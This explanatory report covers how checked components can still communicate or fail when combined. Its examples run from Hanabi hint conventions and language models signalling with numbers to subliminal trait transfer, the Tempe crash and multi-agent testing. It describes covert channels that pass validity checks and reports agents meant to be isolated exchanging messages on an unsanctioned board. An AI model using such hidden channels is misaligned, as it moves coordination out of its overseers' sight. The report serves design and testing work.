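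Cara can see the hands of Ben, Dev and Eve, so she knows that their numbers are 0, 0 and 2. She subtracts these from 6, gets 4, and discards her first card. Eve subtracts 0, 4 and 0 from 6, gets 2, and plays her third. In general, if Ann is player 1, $c_i$ is the number for player $i$'s best move and $g$ is the number of the hint, then

$$g = c_2 + c_3 + c_4 + c_5 \pmod 8,$$

and each player finds their own $c_i$ by subtracting the other three from $g$.

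None of them needs to know which colour Ann named. She might say that Dev's second card is blue, which is true but irrelevant to what Cara should discard.

This strategy averaged 23.00 points over a million simulated games. Cox and colleagues also tested a more complicated version, in which the number narrows down what a card is instead of recommending a move. It averaged 24.68 points and reached the perfect score in about three quarters of games. Simulated players who cheated by looking at their own cards averaged 24.87, so the restriction on communication lowered the average score by only about 0.2 points. According to *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018), a later program using the same idea reached a perfect score in about 90% of four-player games.

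### Limiting capacity and fixing meaning

The choice among eight kinds of hint carries at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Each of the four teammates combines the hint with the hands they can see to work out which of eight moves to make. The four moves together amount to 12 bits, but this is consistent with the limit because each player gets only 3 bits from the hint.

A type limits how much information a message can carry, but not what that information is about. A message with $k$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, whether it is about the colour of a card, the best moves of four players or tomorrow's weather. Designers set $k$ when they declare the type, but the message's meaning depends on how the sender chooses it and how the receiver interprets it, both of which happen inside the components.

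Requiring messages to be true doesn't stop them from acquiring other meanings either. All of Ann's possible hints are true, and she communicates by choosing among them. If $n$ different messages would pass every check in a given situation, the sender's choice can convey up to $\log_2 n$ bits about something else.

Suppose a program places a shop's daily milk order, which should be exactly enough to fill the shelf. If a separate checker calculates the right number from the stock count and rejects every other order, only one value passes, so the quantity can't carry a second meaning. If the checker accepts orders up to two boxes above or below the right number, five values pass. The program could then use its choice of quantity to send about 2.3 bits of information a day about any subject, at almost no cost to the shop.

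If a check leaves the sender only one valid message, the software could write that message itself and the sender is unnecessary. Having software write the message works well for facts such as an agent's position, which ordinary code wrote in one of the MASBench tasks, but it doesn't work for judgements, which are usually the reason for using a language model.

Saying nothing can also have a meaning. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) points out that if players have a convention for when to send a signal, they can infer from its absence that they aren't in one of those situations. For example, if a team always warns a player who is about to discard an irreplaceable card, a player who receives no warning can assume that the discard is safe.

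### Learning to read only what a hint shows

People worked out the hat-guessing code in advance, but agents can also develop codes through self-play, in which they learn by playing many games with copies of themselves. An agent may happen to name a card's colour more often when the card is playable. Its partner learns to play cards whose colour is named, which reinforces the habit, and eventually "green" means "play this". Agents from another training run may learn a different code. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) reports that one type of Hanabi agent averaged 23.97 points when playing with itself, but 2.52 when paired with separately trained agents of the same type.

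They show the problem more simply with a two-player game. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. The players win 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Either player can also end the game early for a small reward.

In self-play, agents learned to signal with the light, but "on" meant "cat" in some training runs and "dog" in others. When Hu and colleagues paired an Alice from one run with a Bob from another, the pair won 10 points about half the time and lost 10 the rest of the time. When trained with off-belief learning instead, Alice spent points to remove the barrier, and every pair earned 5 points.

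Off-belief learning trains an agent to act as if all earlier moves had been random, while expecting sensible moves from now on. Let $\pi_0$ be a player who moves at random and $\pi_1$ the way of playing that the agent is learning. If $h$ is what the agent has seen so far and $s$ is the true state of the game, including hidden cards, the agent values its position as

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(s \mid h,\, \pi_0)}\left[V^{\pi_1}(s)\right].$$

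In other words, it averages over the states that would be likely after random moves, and assumes that everyone plays by $\pi_1$ from there.

Suppose a teammate tells the agent that one of its cards is green, and 40% of the green cards it could be holding are playable. If teammates named colours only for playable cards, the agent could be certain that this one is playable. A random player would name the colour just as often for an unplayable card. The agent would then learn only that the card is green, and the probability that it is playable would be 40%.

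During training, the software draws an imagined state from these probabilities and scores the agent's next move in that state instead of the real one. Relying on a convention therefore brings no reward. But the agent still learns to give useful hints, because it expects its teammates to act on what the hints literally show. Alice would have no reason to pay to show Bob the pet if she assumed that he would also guess at random in the future.

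Hu and colleagues prove that, for games in which players take turns, each choice of $\pi_0$ leads to a single way of playing. Separately trained agents should therefore understand each other's moves. The method can also reintroduce conventions in a controlled way. Level-1 agents are trained as if earlier moves were random, level-2 agents as if level-1 agents had made those moves, and so on. The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi.

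| Agent | With itself | With separately trained agents of the same type | With an agent trained to imitate people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Agents that read hints literally score about 3 points lower (out of 25) than the self-play agents, though the comparison is not exact because the self-play agents used a different neural network. The loss may be worthwhile when agents have to work with strangers. But the method requires a simulator of the whole task and control over the training of every agent, and a company that connects ready-made language models usually has neither. Hu and colleagues also warn that agents will still develop conventions if designers simply give them the literal probabilities as an extra input.

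### Measuring conventions and blocking them

Software can measure how much Hanabi players rely on conventions. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) calculate each play's chance of failure from its literal hints and the visible cards, then compare the average with the actual failure rate. If the average chance of failure is 30% but only 8% of plays fail, the "convention gap" is 22 percentage points.

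The gap was 1.6 points for level-1 agents, 21.7 for level-5 agents and 26.2 for people on a website whose players teach each other conventions. The level-5 agents scored more than the average human team despite their smaller gap, so a larger gap doesn't mean better play. The gap isn't entirely due to conventions, because a teammate who prefers to point out playable cards also produces one.

People differed most from the agents in how they used hints about some cards to point to a different one. When people played a card right after a colour hint about a different card, the gap was 61 points, compared with 14 for level-5 agents. These plays were rare, but they show that players can use a hint about one card to communicate something about another.

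Fukushima and Puphal also tried to suppress the agents' conventions by blocking card plays in situations where the gap was large. Blocking plays in one such situation lowered the score little more than blocking equally common plays at random, because some of the blocked plays reappeared in other situations. Blocking several situations at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, whereas the drops from blocking each one separately added up to 0.77. If a designer forbids an unwanted convention, the agents may therefore convey the same information in another way.

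### Language models that can send only numbers

Hanabi agents learn their conventions over a very large number of games. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary language models use a narrow channel without such training. Two copies of the same model played one of four standard games in which each player either cooperates or doesn't. Whatever the other player does, a player does better by refusing to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and by cooperating in Harmony. In Stag Hunt and Snowdrift, the best choice depends on what the other player does. The prompt described each agent as either cooperative or selfish.

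Before choosing, each agent sent a message of exactly ten numbers with up to three digits each. There are $1000^{10}$ such messages, so each can carry about 100 bits. The prompt told the agents to send a message to the other player, but gave the numbers no meaning. In other conditions, the agents wrote in English, sent nothing or were asked for a random sequence of numbers. Buscemi and colleagues also replaced the agents' messages with numbers from a random-number generator, and repeated all the number conditions in hexadecimal, a notation with 16 digits. They ran 26,880 plays, each lasting one or ten rounds, with four models: GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.

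To measure how far the messages were from random, they calculated the entropy of the numbers,

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log p_i,$$

where $m$ is how many different numbers appeared and $p_i$ is the share of each. The entropy is 1 if all of them were equally common and close to 0 if one number made up nearly all the messages. For GPT-4o's decimal messages in one-round games, it was between 0.39 and 0.50, depending on the game. It was about 0.96 when the prompt asked for random numbers and 0.98 for the generator. All four models' numbers had lower entropy than the generator's in every condition, even when the prompt asked for random numbers.

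In one-round games with decimal messages, the five most common numbers made up between 64.8% and 100% of the numbers sent, depending on the model and the game. The most common ones came from the game's payoffs. In Snowdrift, for example, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate, and a player who exploits a cooperative partner gets 5. When a cooperative GPT-4o agent met a selfish one, the most common exchange was ten 3s from the cooperative agent and ten 5s from the selfish one. If an agent only chooses between ten 3s and ten 5s, its message carries at most one bit of information, out of the 100 bits available.

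The agents' choices don't support reading these numbers as a code for what each agent plans to do. In Stag Hunt, the same pairing exchanged ten 4s and ten 3s in 18 of 50 runs. The cooperative agent then cooperated in nine of those runs and refused in the other nine. In one Prisoner's Dilemma run, an agent sent the start of the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The other agent replied with the next two numbers, so it had recognised the pattern, but it then refused to cooperate.

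Buscemi and colleagues also tested whether agents responded to the numbers they received. For each combination of model, game and personalities, they checked whether an agent's choice was statistically related to the most common number in its partner's message.

| Source of the numbers in one-round games | Combinations with a significant relationship |
|---|---|
| Agents told to send a message | 21 of 60 |
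| Agents asked for random numbers | 23 of 57 |
| Random-number generator | 0 of 53 |

Chance alone would produce about three significant results in each row. Agents therefore seem to respond to numbers that another copy of the same model wrote, even when the prompt didn't ask that copy to communicate. However, some of these relationships may arise because the second agent echoes the first, which the generator can't do. The second agent reads the first one's message before writing its own, and both agents see both messages before they choose. If the second agent echoes the first, and the first agent's choice depends on its own message, that choice will be related to the message it received even if it ignored that message.

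The effect on cooperation varied greatly between models. When two selfish Claude Haiku 4.5 agents played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated 53% of the time with decimal messages and 2% with English ones. Selfish GPT-4o agents cooperated 14% of the time with English messages and never without messages. DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, cooperated less in English (33%) than in the other conditions (74% on average). Switching from English to numbers might therefore make one team more cooperative and another less so.

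Even numbers that no agent had written could change behaviour. Two cooperative Mistral Large agents cooperated only 59% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the software gave them numbers from the generator, compared with 95% when the messages were in English or the agents wrote the numbers themselves. The agents' choices had no measurable relationship to which numbers they received, so the presence of meaningless messages may itself have disturbed the model.

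This study suggests that banning ordinary language won't stop language models from sending each other structured signals. It is not evidence of covert collusion, because the agents were told to communicate and had no reason to hide anything, and Buscemi and colleagues found no shared code. Other researchers have studied the separate problem of language models that deliberately conceal information in messages.

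### Preferences that pass through number sequences

A language model can also pass on its preference for a particular animal to another model that trains on number sequences it wrote. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model receives a prompt telling it that it loves cats, then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. Software discards every answer that contains anything other than such numbers and separators. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the cat prompt, trains on about 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then says "cat" more often than it did before training.

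The filter is a strict type check, and every number in the training data passes it. Limiting the size of each message doesn't help much either, because the student learns from so many messages. If each answer contains ten numbers, 10,000 answers can carry about a million bits, far more than the ten bits needed to pick one animal from a list of a thousand.

The models don't need a code in which some number stands for "cat". Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the effect through the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They compared these activations with the cat prompt and with a neutral one, and took the average difference:

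$$v = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(\text{cat prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\right],$$

where $x$ is a request to continue a sequence and $h$ is the model's activations. Adding $v$ to a model's activations makes it favour cats when it talks about animals, but also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that learns to imitate those numbers ends up with a similar shift in its own activations, and so with the preference.

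Two experiments support this explanation. When Blank and colleagues removed $v$ from the teacher's activations but kept the cat prompt, students trained on the teacher's numbers picked up almost none of the preference. When they removed the prompt and added $v$ instead, the students did pick it up. The explanation also predicts some of the failures. Adding the corresponding difference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs didn't make the model favour those animals, and students didn't learn to favour them from the teacher's numbers either.

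### When the transfer fails

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a common training method that keeps the original model fixed and trains a much smaller set of additional weights. Whether a preference transferred depended on the size of this set, and the best size varied by animal. A preference for dolphins never transferred, and no preference transferred when they trained all the model's weights.

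The student also needed the same system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, in training and in the test. Before training, the model Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers with its usual system prompt, but in only about 13% with an empty one.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started training from different random weights, which would suggest generating training data with a different model as an easy precaution. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show that this precaution reduces the effect but doesn't always prevent it. They trained many small student models on number sequences from teachers that favoured a particular animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers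 had no special preference. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did, and by how much they typically exceeded their own control.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
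| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gains are increases, in percentage points, in the probability that the student names the animal. A gain of 0.8 points is tiny, but chance does not explain it. More than 5,000 students with different starting weights and data order exceeded every control, while chance would rarely produce more than about 590 such students. The largest gains between different models often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary language, so they may overstate the effect in practice.

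Tang and colleagues also got the preference to transfer when they trained all of a small model's weights, which contradicts the claim that the effect is only a by-product of LoRA. Their basic training algorithm needed a much higher learning rate than the usual one, which may be why some earlier attempts with it failed.

In these small models, some of the signal was how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then built artificial sequences by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. These sequences had no meaningful order, but they still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in one family of models and 5–36% in another. Earlier researchers found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in larger chat models, so order probably matters more there. A filter that checks each number separately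 can't detect signals carried by frequency or order.

The traits in these experiments were mostly harmless preferences for animals, trees or colours, and students sometimes learned more than one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that when a teacher preferred one item, its student's preference for similar items tended to rise too. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the transfer in eight new kinds of training task. It also presents a method that identified and prevented the transfer without making the student worse at its task.

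If designers can choose the teacher, it is safer to use one without the unwanted trait than to filter the answers of one that has it. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the control models also trained on number sequences from a model, but their teachers had no preference, and the control models didn't acquire one.

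## Can parts that each meet their specification combine into an unsafe whole?

They can, and engineers have documented such accidents for decades. But in most cases, the specifications also left out something important, and people who could have intervened didn't. A fatal car crash in 2018 had all of these causes.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software had reported no sensor or system failures on that trip.

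The perception stage of Uber's software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The prediction stage used the label and the object's earlier positions to estimate where the object would go. For example, it predicted that a vehicle would follow its lane and that an "other" object would stay still. The planning stage then chose a speed and direction that avoided the predicted paths.

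Whenever an object's label changed, the prediction stage discarded its earlier positions and treated it as new. The woman was crossing from the left, but this is how the software saw her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
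| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the last two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber had limited both how hard the software could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. At about 45 mph, a car braking within those limits needs roughly 42 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop.

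The software then held back its braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep the car from braking violently at false alarms. It gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the operator got no warning when it began. After the delay, the software still couldn't avoid a collision within its limits. In that case, it was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard if that would only soften the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

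### What caused what

The clearest interaction was between labelling and prediction. The perception stage can reasonably revise a label as better data arrive. Discarding an object's history after a new label may also be reasonable if labels rarely change. But together, these rules mean that an object whose label keeps changing never builds up a history, however long the car has tracked it. Testing the prediction stage with steady labels wouldn't reveal this.

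The braking delay would also have done much less harm if the prediction stage had given four seconds' warning, but only 1.2 seconds remained, and the delay used up most of them. A type check wouldn't have caught either problem, since even the wrong labels came from the permitted list.

Other causes were gaps in the specification. The design didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and their operators had occasionally encountered such pedestrians. Testing the prediction stage alone could have revealed this gap. But filling it might not have been enough, because a rule about pedestrians would have applied only to objects labelled as pedestrians, and the system never labelled the woman as one.

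The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The NTSB also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of operators. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely watched the video from inside the cars. People are very poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails, so relying on a lone operator was a weak part of the design.

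Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash with newer software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This suggests that the combined changes were effective, but it doesn't show which mattered most.

### Leveson's account of system accidents

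Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics professor at MIT, argues that accidents involving software usually involve parts that each meet their specification but are unsafe in combination. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, she examined five accidents from the late 1990s and found that in most of them, the hardware and software met their specifications but their combined behaviour was disastrous. She calls these system accidents, and they become more likely when a system has more interactions than its designers can anticipate and when trouble in one part quickly affects the others.

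Mars Polar Lander was probably lost because parts that each met their specification combined unsafely. Sensors in its three legs detected touchdown, and its software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown so that the lander wouldn't tip over. The sensors tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements didn't mention it, so the programmers made no allowance for it. The software probably treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The lander would then have hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

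This is only the most probable cause. In *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, Young told a US House committee that extensive tests supported it, but he also mentioned other possibilities, such as a parachute covering the lander. The lander sent no data during its descent that could settle the question.

If the explanation is right, a touchdown signal was a valid message with false content. The software assumed that a signal meant the lander was on the ground, but the sensors couldn't guarantee that while the legs were unfolding. A contract might have exposed this mismatch. To apply a composition theorem, engineers must compare the software's assumption with the sensors' guarantee, which they can do only if both are written down.

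Better types would probably have helped with another of Leveson's cases. Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because a file of thruster data used English units where the navigation software expected metric ones. If the data's type had included the unit, the software could have rejected the file.

Adding backup components doesn't necessarily help, because a backup can share the same design error. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, the main and backup guidance computers received the same unexpected value, and both shut down as designed. The rocket went off course and exploded.

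Leveson therefore wants a different theory of accidents. The usual approach explains an accident as a chain of failures that starts with a broken part. *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* treats technical and social causes as parts of one process. With the resulting model, STAMP, investigators start from the constraints that the whole system has to obey and work out why nothing enforced them. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* summarises this as treating safety as a control problem. In Tempe, an obvious constraint is that the car must not drive into a person. The software, the operator and Uber's managers could each have helped enforce it, so an investigator using STAMP would examine all three. Engineers can also use a hazard analysis method based on STAMP before an accident happens.

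One could fairly object to the claim that the components "met their specifications". If the lander's software requirements omitted a known false signal, the software specification was arguably defective, and this was an ordinary design error in one component. Leveson accepts that all software errors are design errors, but she argues that the omission mattered because of how another component behaved, so engineers who looked only at the software had little chance of noticing it. She studied systems that had already failed, so her evidence doesn't show how common such accidents are.

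### When one program makes another exploitable

Cars and spacecraft have noisy sensors, which might explain some of these failures. Smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers maintain), have far fewer such problems. They are not contracts in this report's sense of promises about outputs. They hold digital money and call each other through declared functions. The same call in the same state always has the same result, and if any step of a transaction fails, the software undoes all of it.

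Babel, Daian and colleagues (2021), in *Clockwork Finance*, define what it means for such programs to combine safely in economic terms. On many blockchains, a participant called a miner chooses which waiting transactions go into the next block and in what order, and can add transactions too. Let $\text{MEV}(P,s)$ be the most money that participant $P$ could gain in this way when the system is in state $s$. If adding a new program changes the state to $s'$, the program is $\varepsilon$-composable for that participant and state if

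$$\text{MEV}(P,s') \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\text{MEV}(P,s).$$

For example, if a miner could gain at most 50 coins before the new program is added and at most 60 after, the program is composable for $\varepsilon = 0.2$ but not for any smaller value.

One example combines an exchange with a betting program. The exchange trades tokens for ether, a digital currency, and sets its price by keeping the product of its two reserves constant. Suppose it holds 1,000 tokens and 900 ether, so the product is 900,000. The betting program accepts a stake of 100 ether and pays 200 if the exchange holds more ether than tokens at any point before a deadline.

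A miner with 149 ether can stake 100 and sell the other 49 to the exchange. The exchange now has 949 ether, so it must pay out about 51.6 tokens to keep the product the same, which leaves it with 948.4 tokens. The exchange now holds more ether than tokens, so the miner collects the 200 ether. The miner then sells the tokens back for 49 ether and ends up with 249, a profit of 100. These figures ignore fees. The exchange alone offered no such profit, so the betting program isn't composable with it here for any $\varepsilon$.

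Both programs ran as written, and every call was valid. But composability depends on the state of the blockchain. With only 120 ether, no loans and no other trades waiting, the miner couldn't have moved the price far enough. Babel and colleagues doubt that limited funds offer much protection in practice, because blockchain users can take out "flash loans", which they repay within the same transaction.

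We could still blame the author of the betting program for trusting a price that anyone can move. Another of their results is harder to blame on faulty code, because it shows that two copies of the same exchange may not be composable. Let the first hold $b$ tokens and $e$ ether, and the second $b^*$ tokens and $e^*$ ether. A miner who sells $\alpha$ ether to the first exchange and then sells the tokens to the second receives

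$$\frac{be^*\alpha}{b^*e+(b+b^*)\alpha}$$

ether in return. Whenever the two exchanges have different prices, this trade or the reverse one makes a profit if $\alpha$ is small enough. Say the second exchange holds 1,000 tokens and 1,000 ether, while the first still has 900 ether. Twenty ether then become about 21.3.

This is ordinary arbitrage, and it pushes the two prices closer together, which many traders would welcome. A program can therefore fail the definition without doing much harm. The definition measures how much more a well-placed participant can take, and someone still has to judge whether that amount is acceptable.

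Babel and colleagues modelled four widely used financial programs and estimated that miners could extract an average of $56 million a month, partly by reordering other people's trades. They also point out that a program's security may depend on programs that other people add much later, so testing it before release can't establish that it will stay secure. Later researchers have linked the problem to noninterference, the secrecy condition that can fail when secure programs are connected. *A quantitative notion of economic security for smart contract compositions* (2025) cites a paper that describes composability in terms of noninterference.

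### The first offer wins

Smart contracts follow fixed code, but language models can have tendencies that no specification mentions. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where agents acting for customers order meals or hire contractors through agents acting for businesses. The protocol allows five actions: searching, sending text, sending an order proposal, paying and collecting new messages. A proposal lists items, quantities and prices, and an agent that pays must name the proposal it is accepting.

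The customers' agents had instructions to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price, but all the models strongly preferred the first proposal they received. They chose it 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times. It was smaller in the least biased case, where GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5.

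An agent that pays for the first offer before the others arrive still sends a valid message. In a real market, this habit would reward businesses for answering quickly instead of improving their products. This is a prediction that the simulation couldn't test, because its businesses couldn't learn from earlier sales. When offers are equally good, an agent also loses nothing by taking the first.

In another experiment, customers did fare worse when they had more choice. When searches returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers, though they didn't test this explanation separately.

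The preference for first offers is a property of a single agent, and a tester could discover it with one agent and three proposals. The race among businesses to respond fastest would emerge from the interaction between agents. The protocol might prevent this race by holding all proposals until a deadline and then delivering them together. There is some reason to expect this to work, because when a search listed three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often, whatever its position. But Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, favoured the third, so for some agents the change might just replace a preference for the first offer with a preference for a position in the list.

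### Effects that bypass messages

Components can also affect each other through their surroundings. The Volvo in Tempe had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so they were likely to misread each other's signals. The brakes also had no rule for prioritizing commands if both systems sent them.

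A protocol could have settled the second problem by giving one system priority, but not the first, because the radars weren't trying to communicate. Uber fixed the radar problem after the crash by changing its radars' frequency. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the woman's movements and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Switching off the braking system avoided an unwanted interaction but also removed a protection that might have saved her life.

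Software components can interfere in a similar way through a shared file. Suppose a sales agent and a delivery agent both update a file that records a shop's stock of milk as 50 boxes. Both read the file at the same time. The sales agent subtracts the 8 boxes it has sold and writes 42. The delivery agent then adds 20 new boxes to the 50 it read and replaces the 42 with 70. The file now shows 70 boxes when the shop has 62, even though both agents wrote valid integers. Designers can prevent this by locking the file while one agent is using it, as long as they know that both agents use it.

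A shared resource can cause a failure even if every component writes only correct values. If two agents can each spend $100 a day from an account that holds $150, both can stay within their limits and still leave a bill unpaid. The system also needs a limit on their combined spending, which neither agent can enforce by checking only its own payments.

Agents can also communicate through a shared place. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR. Limits on the size or type of official messages don't apply to a channel like this, and proofs about a system's interfaces cover only the channels its designers modelled. Designers can give each agent its own files and accounts, but agents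 writing a program together need to see each other's work.

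## How can a whole system be tested when every part passes its checks?

Testers can't try every combination of components, so they have to choose which ones to run and what to compare the results with. A system with 20 components has

$$\binom{20}{2} = 190 \text{ pairs} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \binom{20}{3} = 1{,}140 \text{ triples},$$

and over a million groups of two or more. Testing the pairs isn't enough. Suppose three agents can each spend $60 a day from an account that holds $150. Any two of them spend at most $120, so every pair passes, but all three together can spend $180.

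Running all 20 components at once tests every pair and triple, but in only one combination of settings. If each component has just two settings, there are 760 ways to set two of the components and 9,120 ways to set three. With established software-testing methods, eight well-chosen runs can cover all 760. But a language-model agent's behaviour can depend on everything it has read so far, and its answers are partly random, so testers have to repeat each run. If each of the 20 agents could use any of four models, there would be about 1.1 trillion possible teams, even without counting differences in the messages they exchange.

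### Separating interaction from individual behaviour

A whole system can fail because of one agent's mistake, even if the agents' interaction causes no problems. If each of ten agents independently makes a serious mistake in 2% of runs, at least one of them does so in $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%, of runs. If one mistake is enough to ruin the result, 18% is the team failure rate to expect from testing the agents separately. A rate of 40% would suggest that the agents make each other worse, and a rate of 5% that they catch each other's mistakes.

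The most direct test is to run the same agents separately and together. It indicates that the runaway milk orders came from interaction between the programs, because the orders ran away only when all ten programs could adjust.

Testers can check whether messages cause an effect by replacing an agent's messages with ones from a different run. The replacements have the right type, length and style but no connection to the current situation. If the agent behaves as before, it probably wasn't using the content of the original messages. Random messages are a cruder control because they can disturb a model by themselves, as the random numbers did with Mistral Large.

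In a third comparison, testers put the same agent among copies of itself and then among other models. Ideally, they replace one agent at a time and give the replacement the same role, because otherwise they can't tell which change affected the result.

### Measuring coordination

Some coordination is hard to see in any single agent's behaviour. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measured it in a guessing game. Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum has to match a hidden target. They can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many players there are. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

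Say the target is 127. If all ten agents search in the same way, they end up alternating between 12 and 13, which give sums of 120 and 130. To reach 127, they have to choose different numbers, such as seven choosing 13 and three choosing 12, without exchanging messages to arrange it.

One of Riedl's tests asks whether the group as a whole predicts its future better than its members do separately. Let $V_t$ be the group's error in round $t$ and $X_{k,t}$ how far agent $k$'s guess is from an equal share of the target. The score is

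$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}),$$

where $I$ again measures shared information in bits.

In a simpler case, two agents each send a bit, and the group's state is whether the bits match. If this state never changes but the bits themselves are random, the current state perfectly predicts the next one, providing 1 bit of information about it. Neither agent's bit alone predicts anything, so $S = 1$. Now suppose the agents always send the same bit and never change it, and the group's state is that bit. The state again provides 1 bit of information about the next state, but so does each agent's bit, so $S = 1 - 2 = -1$. These agents are perfectly coordinated, so a low score doesn't rule out coordination.

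Such scores can be positive by chance, especially in short games. Riedl therefore recalculated them after shuffling the recorded guesses, either between agents or across time. He also subtracted the behaviour of simple programs that each search independently.

He ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first only explained the game, the second also gave each agent a personality, and the third added an instruction to consider what the others might guess. For all three prompts, the typical score was higher than in the shuffled data, but only about 3.5% of groups had a significant score individually. That is no more than expected by chance, so the result depends on pooling the groups. A second test, of pairs of agents, was significant in 32% of groups. A stricter version of this test subtracted the independent searchers and sorted guesses into three levels instead of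 two, and only groups with the third prompt passed it.

The third prompt, unlike the other two, also made the agents' joint guesses informative about the group's next error. Looking at three agents instead of the best two added almost nothing, so pairs were enough to detect the effect in this game, though they may not be in other systems.

The interface was the same throughout, and it gave each agent little more than one bit of information per round. Changing the prompt was enough to alter how the group coordinated, so a team that passes a test may need retesting after someone edits its prompt. But the success rate didn't differ significantly between the prompts. Testers can use the measure to show that a group is more than a collection of separate agents, but not to judge whether that is good or bad. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues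 that researchers should use tests of this kind before they attribute a team's success to emergence. So far, Riedl has tried his test on only one task.

### Same rules, different worlds

Problems that take days to develop need longer tests. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The agents had jobs, memories, more than 120 tools and a town hall where they could vote on new rules, and they had to earn energy to stay alive. The study ran five worlds with the same roles, rules and tools. Four worlds each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four.

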